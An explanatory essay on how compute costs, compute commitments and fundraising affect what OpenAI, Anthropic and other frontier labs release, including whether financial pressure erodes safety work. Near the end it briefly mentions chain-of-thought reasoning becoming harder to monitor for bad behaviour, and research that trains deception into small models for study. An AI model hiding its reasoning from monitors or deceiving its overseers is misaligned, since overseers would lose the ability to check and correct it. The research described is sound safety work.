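# How the cost of computing power, and the money raised to pay for it, shape what frontier AI labs build and release

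## How frontier AI labs are financed and what the money pays for

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence models of the day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the two largest that began as independent start-ups. Google and Meta run labs inside their much older businesses, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. All of them need compute, the industry's term for the chips, data centres and electric power used to build and run AI models.

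Since the start of 2025, investors have paid or promised OpenAI and Anthropic roughly $400 billion combined, mostly to secure compute. The two companies have committed to spending much more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put Anthropic's spending commitments at about $895 billion, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cited a July estimate of more than $665 billion for OpenAI. Much of this spending falls due years from now, and neither company can know what its products will earn by then.

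People disagree about whether obligations of this size change how the labs behave. The need for money could influence which products a lab builds, when it releases a capable model, who may use it and how strictly the lab keeps its own safety promises. Critics argue that this need pushes labs to release models sooner and sell them more aggressively than they otherwise would. The labs usually answer that revenue pays for safety research and gives them a say in how the technology develops. Others doubt that investors matter much, and think competition and a shortage of chips would set the same pace whoever owned the shares. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how the money moves and a careful reading of the headline figures, since a few of the most quoted ones (Anthropic's $23.3 billion quarterly loss, for instance) are easy to misread.

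### What the money buys

Labs use compute for training and inference. Training runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model until it performs well, and inference runs the finished model to answer users. The cost of inference rises and falls with use, so a lab can offset it with what users pay. But a lab incurs the cost of training before the model has any users. Research is also an upfront cost, because a lab tests many ideas in smaller experiments before it risks a full training run on them, and most of those experiments never become a product.

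Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent under $3 billion on compute to serve the customers who brought in the half-year's revenue, which *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the same filing. On those numbers, serving existing customers looks like a very good business, though compute is only one of the costs of serving them.

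Compute is by far the largest expense for frontier AI labs, and it is growing very fast. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a little over half of its operating expenses and a little under half of its revenue. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

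This growth explains why a lab can need outside money even when its models sell well. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model this year, and next year the model brings in $2 billion after the cost of serving it. If development spending grows fourfold each year, the next model costs $4 billion, and the lab is $2 billion short. A year later the second model brings in $8 billion, the third costs $16 billion, and the shortfall is $8 billion. Every model makes a profit, but the lab has to raise a larger sum from investors each year. More generally, the shortfall in any year is the development cost of the model now on sale, multiplied by the difference between the yearly growth factor of spending (four here) and the ratio of a model's earnings to its development cost (two here). The shortfall disappears once that ratio reaches the growth factor.

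The figures are invented except for the fourfold growth, which is You's estimate for Anthropic's total compute. Real labs also have less than a full year to earn the money back. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by early November its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was already the company's most capable general-purpose model, as Deutscher noted.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier, and it grew faster than the company's compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, put the company's cash flow for those six months at positive $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz also calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it.

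Anthropic probably went on to raise more money to cover its future compute bills. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in the future, and the lab often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Some commitments are conditional, meaning they depend on a supplier's financing or approvals, or can be ended early. About $70 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in compute commitments falls due before September 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). By comparison, the company had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September 2026, in cash, short-term investments and credit it could draw on immediately.

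Price is another reason for a lab to sign early. Anthropic told investors that compute bought under short-term deals "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A lab can therefore get cheaper capacity by committing to pay for years, but it gives up flexibility. Suppliers presumably want evidence that a customer can meet such a commitment, and a very large bank balance helps provide it.

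### How a lab raises it

The basic transaction is the funding round, in which a private company sells new shares to investors at an agreed value for the whole company. The pre-money value is the company's agreed value before the new cash arrives, and the post-money value includes that cash. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money value of $965 billion, so its pre-money value was $900 billion and the new investors got about 6.7% of the company (65 divided by 965). The higher the value, the smaller the share existing owners give up for the same cash. A quoted value is based on the price a fairly small group of buyers accepted for a small part of the company, not on an offer for the whole.

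Many of these buyers also sell things to the lab. In a supplier investment, a company that sells chips or cloud computing invests in a lab that is also its customer, and some of the cash may come back to the supplier as payment for compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic and have invested in it. They also compete with it and, as Forlini pointed out, are customers for its models. OpenAI's ties to Microsoft have been even closer. According to the 2025 accounts set out by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion total costs to Microsoft, which owns part of it.

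Investors can also lend the money through a convertible note, a loan that later converts into shares on terms set at the start. Amazon made much of its early investment in Anthropic this way. A note lets the two sides delay deciding what a young company is worth, and until it converts, the investor has a lender's claim on the company. Notes also have an unusual effect on a lab's published losses, which is explained below.

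The last route is an initial public offering, or IPO, in which a company sells shares to the general public and lists them on a stock exchange. Anthropic's took a little under six months. On June 1, 2026, it confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. A prospectus, also called an S-1 after the name of the form, is the document in which a company must describe its finances and risks to possible buyers. Anthropic (2026) said at the time that the number of shares and the price had "not yet been set". The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on October 26, and an amended one with third-quarter results followed on November 2. OpenAI announced a week after Anthropic's June filing that it had also sent in a draft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, but it gave no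 date, and it now plans to list in 2027.

A company going public hires banks, called underwriters, which gauge demand, buy the shares at a small discount and resell them. Anthropic's underwriters had expected a price between $70 and $78 a share. The company sold at $83 and raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), published on the morning trading began.

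Anthropic's IPO of 980 million shares at $83 each came to $81.3 billion, the sum given in the first reports. Much larger totals appeared within days. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the same $81.3 billion in Singapore dollars. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares that Anthropic sold privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Nearly all of that $26.0 billion was therefore investment by suppliers. The underwriters then took up an option to buy 147 million more shares, worth $12.2 billion. When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) gave the final total as $119.5 billion.

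Anthropic took in about $117.6 billion of that before fees. Roughly $2 billion went to existing shareholders, who sold about 24 million of the shares.

The table below lists the main financings since 2019. The amounts before 2026 are those the companies announced at the time, except the $10 billion in 2023, which comes from press reports. Microsoft and OpenAI described that investment only as "multibillion dollar".

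| Date | Company | Money raised | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | OpenAI | $1bn | Investment by Microsoft |
| January 2023 | OpenAI | about $10bn | Investment by Microsoft, spread over several years |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | up to $40bn | Round led by the Japanese group SoftBank; $300bn post-money |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn post-money |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn post-money |
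| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and about two dozen others; company value $852bn |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn post-money |
| June 2026 | SpaceX (owner of xAI) | $86bn | Public listing, the largest on record until November |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11bn, with up to $9bn more to come | Round still unfilled in early November; company value $1.25tn |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $81.3bn at first, $119.5bn in the end | Public listing at $83 a share, with a private sale alongside; company value about $1.5tn |

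As the sums have grown, frontier AI labs have raised money from a wider range of investors. In 2019, Microsoft could easily afford to invest $1 billion in OpenAI on its own. OpenAI's March 2026 round raised $122 billion and required more than twenty investors. By the end of that year, Anthropic had turned to the general public for funding.

### Why a $23.3 billion loss was mostly not a loss of money

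In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses, the cost of running the business, of $17.5 billion. Its operating loss was $567 million. It reported a net loss of $23.3 billion, nearly all of which came from items other than operating expenses.

The other $22.7 billion or so arose below the operating line, where a company records gains and losses on its financing. Most of it came from convertible notes. Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion through a note that the lender can convert into 100 million shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the share price rises to $30, those shares are worth $3 billion. If the lab carries the note on its books at current value, it must then raise the recorded debt from $1 billion to $3 billion and report the $2 billion difference as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash. When the note converts, the lab hands over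 shares and the debt disappears from its books.

Existing shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company than they would have if the lender had paid the later, higher price. The lab still has as much cash to spend as before. Counterintuitively, the charge makes the reported loss larger the more highly investors value the company.

This happened at Anthropic, whose agreed value rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. For the six months to June, it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing its notes. Nolan called the loss one of the largest any company has recorded in a half-year. Mowshowitz thought the notes had in effect already become shares, in which case the charges would not recur.

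Anthropic's small operating loss followed an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company blamed the reversal mainly on expensive short-term compute, and also cited $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations. Those charges didn't use cash either, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter. The company prefers an adjusted measure of profit that excludes both these charges and the shares it gives to staff. By that measure it was still profitable, but compute prices had helped reduce its margin to 15% of revenue, from 19% the quarter before.

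OpenAI's position was quite different. Its net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, according to capefearadvisors. Here too, a large part (about $39 billion) came from below the operating line, leaving an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. Some of that will have been pay in shares, which uses no cash, but a loss this large cannot be mainly non-cash charges. Large losses seem to have continued into 2026. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page by Augment, a firm that trades in private-company shares, repeated a press report that OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was about $5.7 billion and its operating margin around minus 122%, which would mean an operating loss of some $7 billion in three months. These numbers are second-hand and unaudited. If they are even roughly right, OpenAI still depended on investors for its running costs, while Anthropic, by the middle of 2026, did not, and any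 effect of financing on behaviour ought to be easier to find at OpenAI.

### Revenue and annualised revenue

Revenue is what a company earned from customers over a stated period. Young, fast-growing companies often prefer to quote annualised revenue, or "run rate", which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. The company will earn that amount over the next twelve months only if customers keep buying at the same rate.

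Annualised revenue can differ greatly from actual revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $47 billion in May 2026, while its actual revenue from January to June was $16.3 billion. Both figures are right. The second quarter brought in $11.6 billion, which is $46.4 billion at an annual rate, but the first quarter brought in less than $5 billion. When sales more than double in three months, the latest month is a poor guide to revenue over the previous half-year. InterCapital, an investment firm, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of that year and $9 billion at the end of 2025.

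Annualised revenue has no standard definition. Augment noted that most companies scale recent revenue up to a full year, while some do the same with recent bookings, which are orders that customers have placed but not yet paid for. Companies may also differ over whether they report gross revenue, which is everything customers pay, or net revenue, which excludes the part that belongs to others, such as partners that resell the product or have a right to a share of the sales.

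In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had finished the third quarter with $50 billion of net annualised revenue. Investors had believed the number to be much higher, and shares in AI companies fell sharply. A month later, Deutscher repeated the figure and gave a growth rate of 77% over the year. That rate is hard to believe because it implies annualised revenue of about $28 billion in autumn 2025, but OpenAI earned only $13.1 billion in all of 2025, and its annualised revenue was still about $23 billion in early 2026. Whoever calculated the rate probably used a later starting point or a different definition of revenue, which is a common problem with such figures.

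For comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. The gap between $68 billion and $50 billion may be misleading, because the two companies may not subtract the same things.

The definitions matter because investors use them to value the labs. Anthropic's $965 billion value in May was about 20 times its annualised revenue, and the multiple was about 22 when it listed. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value is 25 times its $50 billion of annualised revenue. At these multiples, an extra $1 billion of annualised sales, or about $83 million in a single month, could support another $20 billion or more of company value. A lab that is about to sell shares therefore has a strong reason to want a good recent quarter. Much of this revenue also comes from customers who can cut back or leave at little or no notice, yet the annualised figure helps labs justify signing compute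 contracts that may run for many years.

### Developers that pay from other income

Google and Meta pay for their frontier models mainly with money from the parent company's other business, chiefly advertising, and don't sell shares in a lab. In 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent, made about $100 billion after tax, and Meta made about $62 billion. Managers at these companies can run an AI model at a loss for years if their board allows it, without having to persuade new investors that the model's sales will double. Neither company publishes separate accounts for its models, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the models make money.

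This makes Google and Meta useful for comparison. If labs release quickly or relax a safety rule because they need to raise capital, Google and Meta should do so less than OpenAI and Anthropic. If all four behave alike, competition is the more likely explanation.

The comparison has become less clear-cut in the past year. The Straits Times reported that by November 2026 Alphabet and Meta had both launched plans to raise money on the public markets, so even advertising on that scale no longer covers everything they want to build. Google also supplies Anthropic and owns shares in it, so it gains when Anthropic sells more. SpaceX fits neither group well. It earns money from rockets and satellites but still turned to public investors for $86 billion, and it has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 to Anthropic, a direct rival of its own AI company.

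## The case that capital needs push labs to release faster and sell more

Critics who think money shapes the labs' behaviour usually begin with a mismatch between how a lab buys compute and how it sells its models. The lab commits to computing capacity years ahead and owes much of the money even if the capacity sits idle, while many of its customers pay only for what they use and can stop at short notice. The lab's bills rise on a schedule, so its sales have to rise too, which usually takes better models and more users. Each month the lab holds back a finished model for more testing therefore costs it money. Large obligations make such delays harder to afford, even if everyone at the lab still cares about safety.

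### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The best direct evidence is in Anthropic's prospectus. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company wrote, to generate the cash that its compute commitments require. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes that sentence and reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or 80%, came from businesses that pay according to use. Much of the company's revenue comes under contracts that let the customer cut usage or leave with little or no notice.

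At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in sales that customers had contracted for but it had yet to deliver (its "remaining performance obligations"). That is less than it sold in the second quarter alone, while its own commitments run to hundreds of billions of dollars. To narrow the gap, it offers large customers lower rates if they sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, with a minimum spend.

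There were signs in 2026 that some customers might cut back on AI spending. On the day Anthropic filed its draft prospectus in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) paired the remark with a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that "the value didn't arrive" from their spending on AI. Still, Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in the next quarter, and most customers who could leave had stayed.

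The sentence about growth may overstate the risk, since investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, and lawyers tend to describe risks generously as a result. But the sentence is also close to simple arithmetic, because the commitments are many times larger than a year's sales. Anthropic wrote in the same document that it expects its growth rate to decline. The sentence contains nothing about release dates or safety testing, and a need to grow creates pressure to release models only if growth depends on new ones.

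Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supplied that step on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that a lab that only served its current models would fall behind and soon have no demand. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, guessed that such a lab would make a profit "for two months". A lab that put all its compute into training would do no better, because without revenue it could not raise money or sign new compute deals. Mowshowitz found the same dependence in the prospectus, where Anthropic's central plan was to use its models to build better ones, and where it claimed that it would lose to rivals if this failed.

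The slowdown in Anthropic's growth in the third quarter only partly fits this account. Mowshowitz attributed it largely to a period when the company's models compared poorly with its rivals', though he also mentioned customers' concerns about data retention and a possible seasonal dip. But Anthropic had not been slow to release models. It had released three versions of Opus in succession, and by Mowshowitz's account people disliked all three. If that is right, customers pay for a better model, and a lab gains little by rushing out one they don't prefer.

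Labs also partly choose how much they commit to spend. A lab must reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them, so it has to guess its future sales. Amodei gave the example of a lab that expects $1 trillion of revenue, buys compute to match and then earns $800 billion, and said that "no hedge on earth" could save it. If growth arrives a year late, or runs at fivefold a year instead of tenfold, he said, "then you go bankrupt". He said Anthropic had therefore bought less compute than tenfold growth would need, accepting that it might have to turn customers away. A lab that commits to less spending has more room to be cautious about releases later.

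### A worked example

Suppose a lab has annual sales of $70 billion, holds $50 billion in cash and owes $100 billion this year. If its sales stay flat, it pays what it owes and ends the year with $20 billion. If they fall by 30%, to $49 billion, it ends the year $1 billion short.

Suppose the same lab had started with $150 billion in cash. The 30% fall would leave it with $99 billion, and it could carry on much as before. Its bills and customers are the same in both cases, so the pressure on a lab depends on how much cash it has as well as how much it owes.

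The effect on releases appears in the second year. Suppose sales were flat in the first year, the lab owes another $100 billion in the second, and it begins that year with a finished model worth $2.5 billion a month in extra sales. The lab that started with $50 billion now has $20 billion, so it needs $80 billion of revenue. Its old models bring in $70 billion. The new model needs four months to bring in the other $10 billion, so the lab can delay its release by at most eight months.

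| Cash at the start of year one | Cash after year one, flat sales | Cash after year one, sales down 30% | Longest affordable delay in year two, after flat sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40bn | $10bn | $11bn short | four months |
| $50bn | $20bn | $1bn short | eight months |
| $150bn | $120bn | $99bn | no limit that year |

A month's delay costs each of these labs $2.5 billion. The rich lab can afford it, but the other two can delay only until their cash runs low, and a $10 billion difference in starting cash halves the time available for testing.

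The example leaves out that real obligations usually grow each year, that sales of old models may decline, and that a lab expecting trouble can renegotiate or raise more money. Some of this applied to OpenAI in spring 2026. The company had missed several monthly revenue targets, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly warned colleagues that it might struggle to pay for future computing contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman and Friar called the claims "ridiculous". OpenAI had raised $122 billion weeks before, so any such worry must have been about later years, when it would need investors again.

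### What investors can see

A lab that can't cover its bills from revenue has to sell more shares, and the price it gets depends on how well investors think it is doing. If they halve their estimate of the company's value, its existing owners must give up twice as large a stake for the same cash. A disappointing half-year before a funding round is therefore expensive even for a lab in no danger of running out of money.

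Investors can see a lab's sales, user numbers and new models, but it is much harder to show them months of testing that found nothing alarming. OpenAI had aimed for one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 and had about 900 million by the following February. The miss made some investors uneasy, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting repeated in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Data Center Plans in Question After Revenue Miss*.

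A stock market listing may add to this pressure, because a listed company reports its results every quarter. After Anthropic's June filing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* described a scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot and analysts call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if Anthropic made the right call. Research firm Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted tension between the company's plans for innovation and "the financial progress that investors will demand". By early December Anthropic had been listed for only a few weeks, so there was little evidence to test either prediction.

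Investors could also push labs to be more cautious. A serious accident would be visible too, and SAN acknowledged that the market might value Anthropic more highly for its care. Much depends on how long investors expect to hold their shares. An investor who plans to sell within a year benefits immediately from a fast release and has a good chance of selling before a rare accident happens.

### Gambles with other people's losses

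Shareholders in a company with limited liability can lose only what they paid for their shares. In *Theory of the Firm*, the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed how this can make reckless choices profitable. They observed that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in only $10,000. The owner would be tempted by projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because the owner would get most of the gains from success while the lenders would bear most of the losses from failure. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money and very little of one's own to lose.

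Suppose a firm owes lenders $100 million and can choose between two equally costly projects. One will certainly make the firm worth $110 million. The other has an even chance of making it worth $180 million or $20 million, an average of $100 million. Lenders are paid first, so the safe project gives them $100 million and leaves the owners $10 million. The gamble gives the lenders $60 million on average and the owners $40 million. The owners can therefore expect $30 million more from the gamble, even though it makes the firm worth $10 million less on average.

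Jensen and Meckling's general version, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the gamble, is

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

where S is the value of the owners' shares, B the value of the lenders' claims and V the value of the whole firm. The owners gain whatever the lenders lose, less the damage to the firm as a whole. In the example that is 40 minus 10. They can profit from a bad project as long as it takes more from the lenders than it destroys.

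Lenders can protect themselves, however. If they expect the gamble, they will pay only $60 million for a promise of $100 million, so the owners will bear the cost of the gamble. Lenders can also write limits on the firm's behaviour into the contract. The effect also depends on debt. Without lenders, the owners would choose between a certain $110 million and an average of $100 million, so they would have no financial reason to prefer the gamble.

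That makes it an awkward fit for labs that raise most of their money by selling shares. OpenAI had no debt on March 31, 2026, according to financial statements described in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). But it had around $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute, that don't appear on its balance sheet as debt. A supplier that builds a data centre for a lab is in some ways like a lender, because it collects an agreed price if the lab does well and may go unpaid if the lab fails.

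The likeness is only partial. If a lab fails, a supplier can rent the building and chips to someone else, although probably at a poor price if demand for AI has collapsed. It can also ask for money in advance. Several of the largest suppliers own shares in the labs too, so their losses as creditors might cancel out what they gained as owners from a gamble. Jensen and Meckling's argument gives some reason to worry about a lab that can barely pay its suppliers, but it seems weak as an account of how a well-funded lab treats its creditors.

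The case is stronger when the public bears the loss. People whom a model might harm usually have no contract with the lab, so they can't charge it for the risk in advance as a lender would. For example, a hypothetical lab worth $1 trillion, with no debt, would earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model three months early, but early release carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the lab itself, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion. On average, releasing early leaves the owners $10 billion better off and everyone else $40 billion worse off.

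Parts of this example are real. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurance could in principle make a lab pay for such risks before anything goes wrong, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) judged it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude several kinds of catastrophic loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that companies have less reason to spend on safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

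*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model of one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In this model, the supplier may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefit to others. But competition generally leads the firms building the products to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits.

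But these incentives apply to any profit-seeking company with limited liability, including Google and Meta, which barely need outside investors to fund their models. They explain why a lab might take too much risk, but they don't show that raising capital makes it take more. Selling shares at a high price may even make a lab more cautious, because its owners have more to lose. In the example above, owners would prefer to wait if their lab were worth more than $2 trillion, while owners of a $50 billion lab would risk only $0.5 billion on average by going ahead. The danger is greatest when a lab is running out of money and its shares are already nearly worthless.

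### Insiders and critics in their own words

The best-known complaint of this kind predates most of the fundraising. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. On May 17 he explained why in a series of posts on X, writing that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to ..." (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (Silicon UK, 2024) reports that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its "core priorities" for quite some time. The company defended its safety practices.

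Leike's complaint was about products, and he doesn't blame investors or compute contracts in the passages these outlets quoted. But his team had also been "struggling for compute" in its last months, as Lawfare recounted, even though OpenAI had publicly pledged the team 20% of the company's computing resources. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that compute used for safety can't serve customers or advance the frontier. Amodei said much the same about research in general on the podcast. When demand is higher than a lab forecast, he said, "research gets squeezed" and the lab becomes more profitable. By that account, a safety team could run short of chips because the products were selling well, even without pressure from creditors.

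Later critics pointed to money more directly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argued that "quarterly pressure on public companies to demonstrate progress to investors" leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, traced Anthropic's growth from a $124 million funding round in 2021 to a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, and argued that its founding hope of drawing rivals into a "race to the top" on safety "is colliding with what the company has actually become". Chakravorti, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), objected that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher who quit in February 2026, spoke of "pressures to set aside what matters most", though the passage quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits,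 warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) doesn't mention money.

Amodei has come closest to making this case from inside a lab. "The pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible," he said in the February interview, adding that Anthropic's safety work makes the commercial pressure harder to bear. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) treats this as an admission that the company struggles to balance safety with profit. But Amodei was making a narrower point. Patel had asked whether AI coding tools make programmers more productive, and Amodei was arguing that a company under such pressure has no time to fool itself about that. The remark is good evidence that the pressure exists, but Amodei did not say that Anthropic had given way to it.

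### Whether a lab with large reserves can wait

One objection is that Anthropic looks like the rich lab in the worked example. At the end of September 2026, its liquidity was roughly twice the compute bills due over the following year, and it then raised more than $100 billion by going public. Amodei had said in February that things "would have to go pretty badly" for the company to be in financial trouble. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to need to release a model prematurely to pay bills due in 2027.

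People who hold the capital-needs view can answer that reserves delay the need to grow but don't remove it. Anthropic had most of its money in the bank when it wrote that it must expand revenue rapidly. Its cash covers only a fraction of what it has promised to spend in later years, and the rest will have to come from sales or new investors. If it waits too long now, it may reach those years with weaker products, less cash and an urgent need for more.

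That answer works better for long delays than for short ones. A lab with more than $100 billion could spend an extra month or two on testing without changing its prospects much. Its share price might fall, but it would keep the money it had already raised. A lower price would hurt employees who hold shares and make the next fundraising more expensive, but the lab's leaders could decide to accept that.

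Anthropic has been reluctant to slow down alone. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not other labs do, but it wants any wider slowdown to apply across the industry. Fear of losing ground to rivals is a more likely explanation than trouble paying bills, since the company has so much cash.

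## The case that raising capital and selling products makes safety work possible

Frontier AI labs agree with their critics that they need enormous sums, but they think the money makes AI safer. In their view, nobody can learn to make powerful models safe without studying them. Building these models takes capital, and investors provide that much only to companies that can show revenue. The labs also argue that a careful lab that refused the money would fall behind and leave the most capable models to less careful companies.

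### How the labs came to want so much money

In late 2015 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to start OpenAI as a nonprofit and raise $100 million for it. Elon Musk urged them to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless", according to OpenAI's own history of its dispute with Musk. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In early 2017 its leaders estimated that the compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would cost billions of dollars a year.

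Donors were unlikely to give that much, so OpenAI (2019) set up a company that could take investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. Investors also had to sign a statement that the mission came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

In 2019 OpenAI argued that it needed to raise capital, but said it would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. It dropped that plan about fifteen months later, in June 2020, when it began offering businesses access to its GPT-3 model and explained that products were one way to fund its mission. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in December 2024, says, "We once again need to raise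 more capital than we’d imagined."

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains more fully why safety researchers need the best models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need to experiment on them to prove it.

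Anthropic also pointed out in 2023 that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. The collider cost roughly $5 billion to build. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly twice that on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Governments could perhaps have paid for a frontier safety lab in 2023, but persuading them would be much harder now.

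On the cover of its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that its legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Mowshowitz thought the document played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Companies selling shares have an obvious reason to sound normal, but if Anthropic does intend to give up large profits for safety, its new shareholders are among those who most need to know.

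### Access to the most capable models

Some safety research needs a frontier lab. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad behaviour. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 open letter by Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that Korbak worked at OpenAI on finding out why this reasoning had become harder to monitor in the company's Astra models. An outsider probably couldn't have done that work without knowing how OpenAI trained the models.

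Other safety work needs much less. In *Core views*, Anthropic planned to study deception by training it into models too small to be dangerous, and reported progress in understanding how small language models work internally. A lab can also let outside researchers examine its best models, so safety researchers need access to a frontier model more than they need to own one. The labs can reply that somebody still has to build the model, and that a company that doesn't care about safety may not give outside researchers access.

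How much a safety lab must sell depends heavily on how close to the frontier it has to be. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. For about a year, investors paid for the company's research on a very capable model that it wasn't selling. Such a year would be far more expensive at today's training costs, and the example doesn't show that a lab could do this indefinitely.

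### Money for safety research

The obvious test of the labs' case is how much of their money goes to safety, but no frontier lab seems to regularly publish safety's share of its spending or compute. In 2019 OpenAI said that about 100 employees worked on capabilities, safety and policy, but didn't say how many worked on each. Anthropic said that its $65 billion round in May 2026 would support safety research, more compute, and its products and partnerships, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), but the reported statement didn't give the split. The compute figures reported from Anthropic's prospectus separate research from serving customers, but they count safety experiments as research, along with work to make models more capable.

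OpenAI's promise to give its alignment team 20% of its compute was unusually specific. The team's leader later complained that the team was short of compute, and outsiders had no published accounts to check how much it had received.

A published percentage would also depend heavily on definitions. Anthropic divides its research into capabilities, methods for making models more helpful and honest, and tests of whether those methods work. Suppose a lab spends $9 billion on the first, $800 million on the second and $200 million on the third. It could truthfully report spending either 10% or 2% of its research budget on safety, depending on whether it counts the second category. That category is hard to classify because a model that follows instructions better is both safer and easier to sell.

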